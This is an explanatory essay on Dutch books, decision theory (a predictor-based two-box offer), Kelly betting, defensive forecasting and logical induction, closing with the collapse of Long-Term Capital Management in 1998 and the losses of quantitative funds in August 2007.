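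Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be the buyer's probabilities, before choosing, that the seller predicted a purchase of box 1, box 2 and neither box, respectively. Box 1 contains $3 with probability p₀ + p₂, and box 2 with probability p₀ + p₁. These probabilities add up to 1 + p₀, so at least one box contains $3 with probability one half or more. Since the buyer cannot affect what is in the boxes, buying that box for $1 appears to have an expected gain of at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

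The seller, by contrast, calculates that whichever box the buyer takes has only a 0.25 probability of containing $3, because she has probably predicted the choice and left that box empty. Her expected profit is $1 − 0.25 × $3 = $0.25.

| Calculation | Chance that the chosen box contains $3 | Buyer's average result |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer's, before choosing | At least 50% | At least +$0.50 |
| Seller's | 25% | −$0.25 |
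| Buyer's, after paying | 25% | −$0.25 |

Anna and Ben also both expected to gain from the same trade, but neither accepted the other's probabilities. This buyer accepts the seller's figure from the start and agrees with her calculation immediately after paying the dollar. The loss is still not certain, because the buyer makes $2 a quarter of the time. It would be certain only if the predictor were perfect.

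The seller's advantage need not come from secret information. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that an outside predictor could fill the boxes and hand them to a seller who never looks inside, so she would know no more about the contents than the buyer. The predictor need only be slightly better than chance. With 55% accuracy and a prize of $2.10, the buyer expects to gain at least $0.05 and the seller expects to gain $0.055.

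### Paying to avoid the offer

Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice to get a guaranteed loss without a perfect predictor. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and offers the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for $0.20. The buyer cannot commit on Monday to refusing the boxes.

On Monday, a buyer that follows causal decision theory treats its own Tuesday choice like any other future event. It predicts that it will buy a box and lose $0.25 on average, so it pays the $0.20. It could have kept that money by refusing both offers.

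This loss is certain because the seller keeps the $0.20 whatever is in the boxes, even if the predictor turns out to be no better than chance. But she has to know how the buyer will choose and what it believes about the predictor, since it will pay only if it thinks the predictor's accuracy is above about 73%. Like the sophisticated agent that paid an exploiter to go away, the buyer is sure to end up with less than it would under a plan that it could follow but expects to abandon.

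### Replies from causal decision theorists

Schwarz, in *More troublesome sequential choices*, denies that causal decision theory favours buying a box. On his version of the theory, a choice has to look best by the probabilities the agent has when making it. An agent about to buy box 1 thinks box 1 is probably empty and would rather have box 2. An agent about to buy nothing thinks both boxes probably contain $3. No choice is stable, so Schwarz thinks the agent should remain undecided. If the predictor can't foresee how the indecision will end, the agent makes a profit on average. For example, if the predictor has to guess between the two boxes, the agent gains $0.50 on average and has no reason to pay on Monday. An evidential decision theorist makes no profit, because they don't buy a box.

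If the predictor can foresee how the indecision will end, even indecision is unstable. In that case, Schwarz thinks buying nothing is intuitively better than buying a box, though he can understand the view that rationality neither permits nor forbids any option. On that view, an agent that expects to buy a box should pay the $0.20. Schwarz replies that the theory still doesn't endorse the whole losing sequence, because it doesn't endorse buying the box.

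Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, raises the possibility that nobody could set up the offer. He argues from a related problem, Newcomb insurance, in which the agent chooses one box or two and then bets on whether the predictor foresaw its choice. Neal imagines a participant who can press a button to switch choices until a timer, set to an unknown moment, makes the current choice final. Each choice looks worse once the participant has settled on it, so they keep pressing. The result depends on the exact timing of the presses, which no one could predict without simulating the participant's thoughts in detail. He concludes that in this problem a ban on randomising amounts to a ban on causal decision theory. He leaves open whether the same is true of the two-box offer.

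This defence works only for agents that are almost completely unpredictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had won 61% more rounds than it had lost after about 2.2 million rounds against people. They also note that a seller with the source code of a deterministic program could predict its choices perfectly. Even a buyer who can toss a coin may not be safe, because the seller could empty both boxes if she saw the toss. Tossing the coin would then cause a loss, so a causal decision theorist would choose a box without tossing it.

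Another response is to accept the Monday payment. In *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*, which discusses Newcomb insurance, Schwarz argues that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its future choices like those of another person. In a prisoner's dilemma, both prisoners can do the best they can and still end up worse off than if both had cooperated. A sequence of choices can therefore be worse than some alternative even if none of the choices is irrational.

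Oesterheld and Conitzer accept that some changes of mind over time are reasonable. Before the predictor in Newcomb's problem examines them, causal decision theorists would pay to commit to taking one box. Afterwards they would take both, because the examination has ended their influence over the boxes' contents. Nothing comparable happens between Monday and Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer also imagine that the buyer's wife makes the Monday decision and that the couple share a bank account. Unlike Christensen's couple, who lost money because they disagreed about the weather, this couple have the same beliefs and use the same decision theory, but their account still loses $0.20.

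A causal decision theorist could avoid the certain loss by judging whole plans instead of separate choices. Rothfus's *A plan-based causal decision theory* (2022) develops such a theory in response to a similar argument by Jack Spencer. Oesterheld and Conitzer observe that a buyer who judged plans this way would refuse the Monday offer. But if the only choice is whether to buy a box, there is no earlier plan to follow, and the buyer still loses $0.25 on average.

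They suggest that the buyer could also avoid this loss by using several probability distributions, including one on which box 1 is probably empty and another on which box 2 is probably empty. If it judges each purchase by the distribution least favourable to that purchase, it buys neither box. It can still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more under every distribution. Like the agent with separate buying and selling prices, it gives up the single probability function that made both sides of a bet look attractive at some price.

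The buyer accepts the predictor's accuracy, so its expected loss is not simply an error about the world. To show that the purchase is irrational, a critic must also show that the buyer should use the probabilities it will have once it has chosen, and the two decision theories disagree about that. The case against Agent 2 needs a simpler extra premise. If the coin is fair, Agent 2's quote of 0.55 for heads is inaccurate, but it is irrational only if Agent 2 has a reason to accept 0.50, such as knowing that this is the chance.

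## How wrong can the exploiter's model be before the exploiter loses?

If the coin is fair, Agent 2 loses money on average by quoting 0.55 for heads. But an exploiter must choose its bets using its own estimate, which may also be wrong. An exploiter that keeps reinvesting its winnings grows its wealth in the long run only if its model is closer to the truth than the agent's quotes are.

### The growth formula

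Suppose exactly one of several outcomes happens in each round. Outcome i has true probability pᵢ. The agent quotes a price of qᵢ for a ticket that pays 1 if outcome i happens, and its prices add up to 1. The exploiter believes the probability is rᵢ, so it spends a fraction rᵢ of its wealth on that ticket. It stakes all its wealth in every round, but it covers every outcome it thinks possible and never borrows. John Kelly analysed this method in 1956, and gamblers call it Kelly betting.

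If outcome i happens, the exploiter's wealth changes by a factor of rᵢ/qᵢ. Factors from successive rounds multiply, so their logarithms add. By the law of large numbers, the average logarithm per round settles at

G = the sum of pᵢ × ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) over all outcomes.

The relative entropy D(p‖q) measures how far the quotes q are from the true probabilities p:

D(p‖q) = the sum of pᵢ × ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) over all outcomes.

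It is zero if q equals p and positive otherwise. Since ln(rᵢ/qᵢ) = ln(pᵢ/qᵢ) − ln(pᵢ/rᵢ), the growth rate is

G = D(p‖q) − D(p‖r).

The exploiter's wealth grows at a rate equal to the agent's error minus the exploiter's error. This rate is highest, at D(p‖q), when the exploiter knows the true probabilities.

Agent 2 quotes 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails on a fair coin. If an exploiter correctly believes the coin is fair, its log wealth grows by about 0.0050 per toss, which means its wealth grows by about half a per cent. If it instead puts the chance of heads at 0.40, its log wealth falls by about 0.0154 per toss. It breaks even at 0.45, which is as far below the true chance as Agent 2's quote for heads is above it.

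The exploiter that believes the probability of heads is 0.40 is right that heads is overpriced, and its average wealth rises by 3% per toss. But it bets too much. It loses 27% of its wealth on heads and gains 33% on tails, so one head and one tail leave it 3% poorer. After 100 tosses, its average wealth is about 20 times the starting amount because a few very lucky sequences pull up the average, but its median wealth is only 0.21 times the starting amount. An exploiter that cared only about average wealth would do even worse. *Gambling and Rényi Divergence* (Bleuler, Lapidoth and Pfister, 2019) shows that it would put everything on one outcome, which here is tails, so it would go broke the first time the coin landed heads.

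An exploiter that doubts its model can bet less, which is called fractional Kelly betting. If the exploiter that believes 0.40 keeps half its wealth in cash, it gains about 0.0038 per toss instead of losing 0.0154. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012) show in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* that such a bettor behaves like a full Kelly bettor whose beliefs lie between its own and the market's. This exploiter makes money as long as it keeps more than a third of its wealth in cash. But betting less can turn a loss into a gain only if the exploiter is right about which ticket is overpriced. If it thinks the probability of heads is above 0.55, it loses whatever fraction it bets.

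If the exploiter assigns zero probability to an outcome that can happen, D(p‖r) is infinite and the exploiter eventually loses everything.

### Separating the certain gain from the rest

Agent 1's quotes of 0.55 for heads and 0.50 for tails add up to more than 1, so the exploiter wants to sell both tickets. If it sells the heads ticket for 0.55 and adds 0.45 of its own money to cover the payout, it ends up with 1 on tails and nothing on heads, which is the same as buying a tails ticket for 0.45. Similarly, selling the tails ticket for 0.50 is the same as buying a heads ticket for 0.50. Together the two positions cost 0.95 and pay 1 whichever way the coin lands.

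In general, let s be the total price of covering every outcome, and let q/s be the agent's prices rescaled to add up to 1. The growth rate is then

G = ln(1/s) + D(p‖q/s) − D(p‖r).

The term ln(1/s) contains no probabilities. The exploiter can guarantee exactly this much log growth per toss by spending its money in proportion to the prices, which multiplies its wealth by 1/s whatever the outcome. The guaranteed growth is ln(1/0.95), or about 0.0513 per toss, against Agent 1 and zero against Agent 2.

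| Exploiter's stakes | Log growth per toss against Agent 2 | Log growth per toss against Agent 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the prices | 0 | +0.0513, certain |
| 0.50 on heads | +0.0050 | +0.0527 |
| 0.45 on heads | 0 | +0.0477 |
| 0.40 on heads | −0.0154 | +0.0323 |
| 0.30 on heads | −0.0822 | −0.0345 |

Against Agent 1, even a perfect model adds only 0.0014 to the certain gain. An exploiter that trusts a bad model can turn that gain into a loss, for example by staking only 0.30 on heads.

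Bookmakers set their prices so that s is above 1, which makes ln(1/s) a cost to the bettor. Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, had four AI models forecast all 104 matches and place virtual bets. They scored the forecasts partly by log-loss, the average of −ln(the probability given to the actual result), so lower is better. The best model, Grok, scored 0.803, against 0.807 for the bookmakers' odds after removing their margin. A bettor who staked all its money on every match, divided among the outcomes in proportion to Grok's probabilities, would have gained about 0.004 per match in log wealth from the better forecasts but lost 0.049 because the prices added up to about 1.05. After 104 matches, it would have had roughly 1% of its money left. Bleuler and colleagues show that when s is above 1, a Kelly bettor should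 keep some of its wealth in cash.

Grok's actual bets returned 10% on the money staked, and the other three models' returns ranged from −18% to +8%. But betting $100 on the favourite in every match would also have returned 10%, because favourites won slightly more often than the odds implied. So Grok's profit is weak evidence that it predicted the matches better than the bookmakers did.

Even an exploiter with a perfect model can lose through bad luck. *A resource theory of gambling* (Arcos, Renner and Oppenheim, 2025) shows that the growth formula is exact after any number of rounds if the observed frequencies replace the true probabilities. An exploiter that correctly treats the coin as fair loses to Agent 2 if more than about 52.5% of tosses land heads. The chance of this is 31% after 100 tosses and 5% after 1,000.

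### An exploiter that learns

An exploiter doesn't have to start with a good model. Suppose it has 1,000 models of the coin, one of which is right, and bets an equal share of its capital according to each. Its total wealth is always at least a thousandth of what it would have had by backing the right model from the start, so its log wealth is lower by at most ln 1,000, or about 6.9. At 0.0050 per toss, the exploiter recovers this against Agent 2 in about 1,375 tosses on average, but it needs about 3,850 tosses to be about 98% sure of doing so.

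When an exploiter divides its capital among several models, the capital behind each model changes after each toss in proportion to the probability that model assigned to the result. Capital therefore moves between models as credence does under Bayes' rule, so the exploiter learns without a separate procedure for choosing a model. Beygelzimer and colleagues found the same pattern in a market of Kelly bettors, where prices are averages of the bettors' beliefs weighted by wealth.

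The information theorist Thomas Cover extended this idea to infinitely many strategies. His universal portfolio spreads capital over every fixed mix of a set of shares. An investor with a fixed mix keeps trading to hold each share at a constant fraction of their wealth. *Cover's universal portfolio, stochastic portfolio theory and the numéraire portfolio* (Cuchiero, Schachermayer and Wong, 2016) describes a market in which one share's price never changes and the other's alternately halves and doubles. Holding either share alone produces no long-run growth. But an investor who rebalances every period to keep half their wealth in each share multiplies that wealth by 3/4 and then by 3/2, a gain of one eighth every two periods. The universal portfolio eventually grows at the same rate as the best fixed mix, without anyone having to know that mix in advance.

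For two assets, one version of the universal portfolio costs at most ½ ln(n + 1) + ln 2 after n rounds, a bound that *Universal Log-Optimality for General Classes of e-processes and Sequential Hypothesis Tests* (2025) attributes to Cover and Erik Ordentlich. For the coin, this bound is about 4.3 after 1,375 tosses, and the exploiter's expected gain from knowing the right model exceeds the bound after about 800 tosses. The cost per toss shrinks towards zero. If the data may be adversarial, no method can make the total cost grow more slowly than logarithmically, according to *Cover meets Robbins while Betting on Bounded Data* (Agrawal and Ramdas, 2026).

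These limits on the cost of learning hold for every sequence of results, so they need no probability model. But they don't guarantee a profit, because the best fixed strategy may not make one either. If Agent 2 is right about the coin, the exploiter has nothing to gain but still pays the cost of learning. In the worst case, it could lose almost 99% of its capital over 1,375 tosses. It can cap the loss at half by keeping half its capital in cash, which lowers the logarithm of its final wealth by at most ln 2, or about 0.69. Agrawal and Ramdas use a similar split to combine the advantages of two betting strategies.

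### Betting as a test of the agent

An exploiter's winnings can also be evidence about the agent's quotes, even if nobody trusts the exploiter's model. Glenn Shafer and Vladimir Vovk developed a theory of probability based on such bets in *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Probability and Finance* (2019). In an example from *The Language of Betting as a Strategy for Statistical and Scientific Communication* (2019), a critic who doubts a weather forecaster starts with $1 and bets every day at the forecaster's own odds, never risking more than that $1 plus any winnings. If the critic has $1,000 after a year or two, that is strong evidence against the forecaster.

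If the forecasts are right, the chance that the critic ever multiplies the starting money by C is at most 1/C. Vovk, Takemura and Shafer derive this in *Defensive Forecasting* from Doob's inequality, a standard result about fair games. So if the critic multiplies the money by 1,000, the forecaster has to conclude either that the forecasts were wrong or that something happened that they gave at most a one-in-a-thousand chance. This holds whether the critic bet on a theory, a hunch or a whim.

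The test uses the agent's own probabilities, which partly answers the question of whose probabilities should count against an agent. It can show that the agent's quotes were wrong, but not that the agent was irrational to make them. An exploiter that knows the coin is fair needs about 1,375 tosses on average to multiply its money by 1,000 against Agent 2.

The critic has to announce each bet before the result is known, and the calculation has to include failed attempts. If 1,000 critics each start with $1 and one finishes with $1,000 while the others lose everything, the group has only broken even. Statisticians now use such bets to evaluate AI models. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) includes a version in which the bettor's wealth measures the evidence against each possible value of the quantity being estimated.

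### Forecasts that defend against an exploiter

An agent that knows how an exploiter will bet can protect itself without knowing any probabilities. In the game that Vovk and colleagues study, the exploiter first announces how many tickets it would buy at each price p. Call this number S(p), with negative numbers for sales. The agent then chooses its quote as follows:

- If S(p) is zero at some price, quote that price, so that no trade takes place.
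- If the exploiter would buy at every price, quote 1.
- If the exploiter would sell at every price, quote 0.

If S is continuous, the exploiter must either make no trade, pay 1 for a ticket that pays at most 1, or give a ticket away, because a continuous function can't change from positive to negative without passing through zero. The exploiter never gains in any of these cases. For example, if the exploiter would buy heads tickets below 0.50 and sell them above 0.50, the agent quotes 0.50. This works even if the coin always lands heads, as long as the exploiter doesn't change its betting.

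But forecasts that defeat one exploiter may fail against another. In *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting*, Perdomo and Recht (2025) ask how to keep the average forecast close to the average outcome. One of their solutions is to predict that each outcome will repeat the last one. For rain, the forecaster quotes a probability of 1 after a wet day and 0 after a dry day. Over T days, the two averages differ by at most 1/T. But if wet and dry days alternate, the forecaster is wrong every day, and an exploiter who notices the pattern makes 1 each day.

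The agent can defend against many exploiters at once by treating them as a single exploiter. Suppose 1,000 betting strategies start with equal capital and none can go into debt. If the agent chooses its quotes so that their combined capital never grows, no strategy can end up with more than 1,000 times its starting capital. The logarithm of this limit, ln 1,000, is the same as the learning exploiter's cost.

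The defence requires S to be continuous. An exploiter that buys one ticket at any price below 0.50 and sells one at any price of 0.50 or above will trade at every price the agent could quote. If a coin-tosser sees the quote and makes the coin land heads when it is below 0.50 and tails otherwise, the exploiter always wins. Vovk and colleagues apply their method to a similar example and find that the forecasts approach 0.50, where the exploiter can win only by distinguishing between prices that are closer and closer together.

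### Unbounded gain at bounded risk

An agent with limited computing power may also give incoherent quotes because it hasn't worked out which statements imply which. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, coherence requires the agent to be at least as confident of that as of 1 + 1 = 2, even if it has never calculated the digit. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one.

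"Logical Induction" describes a market that prices tickets on mathematical statements every day while a separate process slowly produces proofs. The paper values a trader's holdings under every assignment of true and false to the statements that is consistent with the proofs so far. A trader exploits the market if its possible net worth never falls below some fixed limit but has no upper limit. The market is a logical inductor if no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can exploit it.

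Suppose the market always prices "1 + 1 = 2" at $0.50, and a trader buys one ticket every day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader has risked at most $5 and then makes 50 cents a day forever. A trader can also profit without an opinion about what is true. If the price of a statement keeps falling below $0.40 and rising above $0.60, the trader can buy low and sell high, making at least 20 cents each time. A logical inductor's prices must therefore settle down, and Garrabrant and colleagues prove that they are coherent in the limit. If nobody has an efficient way to predict the late digits of π, a logical inductor comes to assign a probability of about 10% to "the nth digit is a 7".

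"Logical Induction" proves that a computable logical inductor exists. As in defensive forecasting, traders' strategies must respond continuously to prices, which makes it possible to find stable prices. The limit on traders' computing power serves a similar purpose to the equal-information condition, since it excludes traders who could win simply by calculating much more than the market can.

The logical induction criterion allows any finite loss. A logical inductor can have incoherent prices today and lose to a Dutch book, as long as no efficient trader can make unlimited profits. Garrabrant and colleagues call their algorithm impractical. Their guarantees apply mainly in the limit, and the bounds on how soon the prices become reasonable are poor.

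### What the long run requires

An exploiter that relies on long-run growth needs enough capital to last until the long run. Stuart Armstrong overlooked this in a forum post arguing that expected-utility maximisers can expect to be money-pumped. He later withdrew the argument and explained his mistake in *Post retracted* (2009). He imagined a contract with equal chances of paying £1 and £2. An agent whose utility isn't proportional to money will usually value this contract at something other than £1.50. Armstrong thought an exploiter could trade large numbers of these contracts at the agent's price and, by the law of large numbers, make a certain profit.

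Suppose an agent that likes risk pays £1.60 for each contract. The exploiter makes 10p on average but loses 40p whenever a contract pays £2. An exploiter that starts with £4 goes broke if the first ten contracts all pay £2, which has a 1 in 1,024 chance of happening. A larger reserve makes bankruptcy less likely but increases what the agent could win. Armstrong came to see that the agent gains utility because it values the small chance of a huge win more than the money it will probably lose. Only an exploiter with infinite resources could be certain of taking all the agent's money.

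If the agent dislikes risk, the exploiter would instead buy contracts from the agent for less than £1.50. But the exploiter can buy only as many as the agent owns, and each sale raises the agent's utility by removing a risk. Armstrong treated a profit at step 4 of the scale as if it were at step 1.

The agent's capital matters too. An exploiter can't turn $1 into $1,000 unless the agent has $999 to lose and will accept bets that grow with the exploiter's wealth.

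The exploiter also needs many bets. If it could bet against Agent 2 only once a year, it would need about 1,375 years on average to recover the cost of its 1,000 models. The forum post *In conclusion* makes a similar point. It recommends expected utility for nearly all decisions but argues that the threat of money pumps does not constrain an extreme choice that the agent will face only once and cannot average with others.

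Finally, the agent has to keep making the same mistake. Suppose Agent 2 starts with equal credence in each of 1,000 models of the coin, including the right one, and updates by Bayes' rule. An exploiter that knows the right model from the start can multiply its money by at most 1,000, however many tosses there are. If Agent 2 never changes its quotes, the same exploiter multiplies its money by about 1,000 every 1,375 tosses.

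## Why did Long-Term Capital Management and similar funds fail?

Long-Term Capital Management (LTCM) had most of what an exploiter needs to profit on average, including billions of dollars, thousands of separate trades and models that had worked for four years. It was a hedge fund, a lightly regulated investment fund for institutions and wealthy people, founded by John Meriwether, a former bond trader at Salomon Brothers. His partners included Robert Merton and Myron Scholes, who won the 1997 Nobel prize in economics for their work on option prices. The fund returned 20% in 1994, 43% in 1995, 41% in 1996 and 17% in 1997, according to Fleming and Liu's *Near Failure of Long-Term Capital Management*, a history published by the Federal Reserve. It lost about 90% of its capital in August and September 1998.

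### A trade in two government bonds

LTCM looked for pairs of similar assets whose prices should come together. One of the simplest trades of this kind uses US government bonds. The newest 30-year bond is the easiest to sell quickly, so buyers pay slightly more for it and accept a slightly lower yield (the annual return at its current price). Pension funds and insurers hold many of the older bonds and rarely trade them. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie reports in *Arbitrage*, a chapter of his 2006 book *An Engine, Not a Camera*, that in the 1990s the gap in yield between the newest bond and the one before it was seldom much more than 0.10 percentage points.

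Once the government issues another bond, the newest bond is no longer the newest, and the gap should shrink. A trader can therefore buy the older bond and sell the newer one short, which means borrowing it, selling it and buying it back later. A rise or fall in interest rates affects both bonds about equally, so the trader is betting only on the gap.

Suppose a fund buys $1 billion of the older bond, which yields 5.60%, and shorts $1 billion of the newer one, which yields 5.50%. For bonds this long, each 0.01-point change in the gap between the yields is worth about $1.5 million. If the gap halves, the fund makes $7.5 million, only 0.75% of $1 billion. The fund makes the trade worthwhile by borrowing nearly all the money. MacKenzie describes an LTCM trade with a position 40 to 50 times the capital behind it. At 40 to 1, the bond trade needs $25 million of capital.

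| Gap in yields (starts at 0.10 points) | Fund's profit | Return on $25 million of capital |
|---|---|---|
| Narrows to 0.05 | +$7.5 million | +30% |
| Widens to 0.20 | −$15 million | −60% |
| Widens to 0.27 | −$25.5 million | −102% |

These figures leave out the cost of borrowing the newer bond, which can use up the whole profit if many traders want to borrow it.

Lenders demand more collateral as the gap in a convergence trade widens. If the gap reaches 0.27 points, the fund has lost its $25 million and must close the trade, even if the gap later disappears. A fund that borrows this much therefore has to know how likely the gap is to widen that far before it disappears, which puts its trade at step 4 of the four-step scale. Traders thought of convergence trades as certain to make money for anyone who could hold them to the end. On that view, the trades need hardly any forecast and belong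 near step 1.

### The losses of 1998

The main official account is *Hedge Funds, Leverage, and the Lessons of Long-Term Capital Management* (1999), by the President's Working Group on Financial Markets, which consisted of the heads of the US Treasury, the Federal Reserve and two market regulators. At the end of 1997, LTCM returned $2.7 billion to its investors but apparently kept its positions the same size, so it entered 1998 with less capital behind each trade.

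| Date in 1998 | LTCM's capital |
|---|---|
| 1 January | $4.8 billion |
| 31 July | $4.1 billion |
| 31 August | $2.3 billion |
| 23 September, before the rescue | About $0.4 billion |

On 17 August, Russia devalued the rouble and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky and hard-to-trade assets and bought safe ones, which widened most of the gaps that LTCM expected to narrow. It lost $550 million on 21 August alone. At the end of the month it held more than $125 billion of assets. That was 26 times its capital in January but 54 times the capital it had left, so a further fall of less than 2% in the assets' value would have wiped out its remaining capital.

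On 23 September, fourteen banks and brokerage firms, which stood to lose most if LTCM collapsed, put in about $3.6 billion in return for 90% of the fund. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York hosted the talks but lent no money. These firms had also helped create the problem. The US General Accounting Office's *Long-Term Capital Management* (1999) blames weak credit controls at banks and brokers for letting the fund grow so large and borrow so much.

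### A model fitted to calm years

LTCM's risk model predicted that the fund's returns would have a standard deviation of 14.5% a year, or about 4.2% a month. In August the fund lost 44%, more than ten monthly standard deviations. If the model had been right, a loss that large would almost never happen.

Part of the error was underestimating correlation, which measures how closely positions move together, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (in lockstep). MacKenzie reports that LTCM's positions had correlations of 0.1 or less over five years of data. The partners allowed for worse conditions by testing correlations of about 0.3, but in the crisis correlations rose to about 0.7.

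If a fund holds thirteen equal positions, a rise in the correlation between them from 0.3 to 0.7 increases the standard deviation of the total by about 43%. The August loss would still be more than seven standard deviations, so the individual gaps must also have moved much further than the model allowed. Even if the 14.5% figure dates from before LTCM returned the $2.7 billion, which raised the risk per dollar of capital by about half, the loss is still nearly five standard deviations.

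Jorion (2000), in *Risk management lessons from Long-Term Capital Management*, blames the fund's failure on its reliance on a short history and the concentration of its risks. He also points out a bias from using the same statistics to measure risk and to choose positions. Suppose 100 trades are equally risky, but ten of them happened to have five quiet years. A program that maximizes profit per unit of measured risk will put most of the money into those ten, and the portfolio will look safer than it is. The quiet trades may also resemble selling insurance, which earns a steady income until a rare disaster causes a large loss.

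MacKenzie disputes the popular story that LTCM trusted its models blindly. The traders had often built the models themselves, deliberately raised the risk estimates above the historical figures and tested the portfolio against crashes and defaults. Their estimates had even looked too cautious, because the fund's actual standard deviation, 11%, was lower than they had estimated. But the President's Working Group on Financial Markets concluded that LTCM underestimated the effect of its own positions on markets. Data from before 1998 could not have fully revealed that effect, because LTCM's positions and other traders' copies of them kept growing.

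### Too many funds in the same trades

LTCM tried to hide its trades, but its profits were well known, and other banks and hedge funds looked for the same opportunities. MacKenzie argues that by 1998 they collectively held a "superportfolio" of overlapping positions. The overlap probably helped LTCM at first, because other traders' purchases made prices converge faster. In July 1998 the new owners of Salomon Brothers closed its US arbitrage desk and sold its positions quickly. After Russia's default, other traders with losses sold too. Each sale widened the price gaps and caused losses for everyone who held the same positions.

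A general rush into safe assets would also have widened many of these gaps, so MacKenzie looked for cases where the two explanations imply different results. One test uses swap spreads. A swap is a contract to exchange fixed interest payments for variable ones, and the swap spread is the fixed rate minus the yield on a similar government bond. The spread tends to rise when people worry about banks. LTCM had bet that swap spreads would fall in the US and Britain and rise in France, while its bets in Japan roughly cancelled out.

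| Country | Average spread, June–July 1998 | Average spread, September 1998 | Rise, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US | 0.41 | 0.64 | 0.23 |
| UK | 0.52 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| France | 0.17 | 0.23 | 0.06 |
| Japan | 0.34 | 0.41 | 0.07 |

The spreads rose most where LTCM and its imitators had to close bets that they would fall. In France, closing their bets would have pushed the spread down, which could explain why it rose so little. MacKenzie had price data for nine of LTCM's thirteen main positions. All nine fitted the imitation theory, while five were inconsistent with a simple rush to safety and the other four may have been too.

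The evidence has weaknesses. Nobody knows exactly what the imitators held, so MacKenzie used LTCM's own positions as a proxy. The price data came from JWM Partners, the fund Meriwether started after LTCM. Several of the main witnesses were LTCM partners, who had a reason to prefer this explanation to one that blamed their model. Still, some price changes are hard to explain any other way. LTCM owned a few hurricane bonds, which lose money if a hurricane causes enough damage. The price of these bonds fell 20% on 2 September, when news of the fund's losses got out, although hurricanes had not become more likely.

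Other traders could also exploit LTCM's predicament. It was under pressure to sell, and its trading partners knew roughly what it had to sell. Banks that had bought options from LTCM could claim more collateral by valuing those options as highly as possible. LTCM could dispute the valuations, but the outside dealers who would settle disputes also expected it to fail. MacKenzie reports that LTCM lost about $1 billion on these options, nearly half its September losses.

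### Running out of money before prices converge

In "The Limits of Arbitrage" (1997), published the year before LTCM's collapse, the economists Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny described how a trader can be right about a price and still fail. In "The Dynamics of Financially Constrained Arbitrage" (2017), Gromb and Vayanos credit them with the first model in which prices and specialist traders' capital affect each other.

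Suppose a bond issue is certain to pay $100 million eventually. Its price today is the total that ordinary investors and specialist traders invest in it.

1. Ordinary investors put in $60 million and the specialists put in $20 million of their clients' money. The issue costs $80 million, and the specialists own a quarter of it.
2. Ordinary investors take fright and will now put in only $50 million. If the specialists simply kept their quarter, the price would fall to about $67 million.
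3. The specialists' clients see the loss and withdraw another dollar for every dollar lost. The specialists sell bonds to pay them, which lowers the price and adds to the loss.
4. The price settles at $60 million. The specialists have lost $5 million and repaid $5 million, so they have $10 million left in the bonds.

A buyer at $80 million would eventually gain 25%, and a buyer at $60 million would gain 67%. The specialists were right about the bond all along, but they have half as much to invest at the lower price, when the potential profit is much larger.

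The clients may be behaving reasonably, since a loss is some evidence that the specialists have a bad model, and clients cannot easily tell a bad model from bad luck. An exploiter with a Dutch book could easily prove to them that it cannot lose, but one that relies on probabilities can show them only its reasoning and its record, which the loss has just made worse.

To guard against nervous clients, LTCM had made investors commit their money for at least three years. Most of its imitators had no such protection. One Salomon trader told MacKenzie that some funds expected clients to start leaving after a loss of about 15%, so they closed positions they still believed in. Managers at banks also ordered traders to close positions. These sales hurt LTCM, whose own immediate problem was its trading partners' demands for collateral. LTCM had also made itself more vulnerable by returning the $2.7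 billion. If it had kept that money and made the same trades and losses, it would have had about $3.1 billion in late September instead of $0.4 billion, though LTCM's partners might have used the money to make larger bets.

Gromb and Vayanos model specialists who must back their trades with collateral. In one version, every specialist trades in all the markets, and the price gaps in those markets are otherwise unrelated. The gaps become perfectly correlated because a loss in one market leaves less capital for the others, which resembles the jump in LTCM's correlations. But each gap varies less than it would if every specialist kept to one market. Wider gaps also raise the specialists' profits, which gradually rebuild their capital, whereas LTCM's lenders did not give it time to recover this way.

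### What happened to LTCM's positions

If LTCM's forecasts were right and its capital was too small, its positions should have recovered under owners who could wait. The Los Angeles Times' *Long-Term Capital Turning a Profit* did report a profit for the new owners in November 1998, after the Federal Reserve had cut interest rates. According to the newspaper's *Long-Term Capital to Repay Banks, Investors*, the fund gained 14.1% between the rescue and the end of June 1999, but only 4.1% of that came in 1999. Fleming and Liu report that the fund sold most of its remaining positions and had returned the rescuers' money by the end of 1999.

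The fund had about $4 billion after the rescue, so a gain of 14.1% over nine months was less than $0.6 billion. That made up only about an eighth of the roughly $4.4 billion it had lost since January 1998. The new owners were selling positions during those months, so they may have missed later gains. One of LTCM's best-known price gaps, between the shares of Royal Dutch and Shell, did not close until 2001.

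The rescue also changed what happened next by removing the fear of a sudden sale of the whole portfolio, so the profits are not a clean test of the original forecasts. They suggest that LTCM was often right about the direction prices would eventually move. But its plan depended on surviving until then, and it had seriously underestimated the risk that it wouldn't. More capital would probably have helped, but the partners would have known they needed it if they had used a better model.

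### August 2007

Nine years later, several funds that traded shares by computer lost large sums in three days, though the stock market hardly moved for the first two of those days. To find out why, Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, simulated a simple strategy with data on thousands of US shares. Every day it buys shares that did worse than average the day before and shorts those that did better, with larger stakes in shares that were further from the average. It buys and shorts equal total amounts, so a rise or fall in the market should have little effect. The strategy makes money if the previous day's price movements tend to reverse.

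The strategy's average daily return before trading costs was positive in every year from 1995 to 2007, but it fell from 1.38% to 0.13% as more money went into similar strategies. Khandani and Lo calculated that a fund would have needed positions worth almost nine times its capital in 2007 to match the return that positions worth twice its capital had produced in 1998. They therefore simulated both the basic version and one with positions worth eight times its capital.

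| August 2007 | Basic strategy | Strategy with positions worth 8 times capital |
|---|---|---|
| Tuesday 7 | −1.16% | −4.64% |
| Wednesday 8 | −2.83% | −11.33% |
| Thursday 9 | −2.86% | −11.43% |
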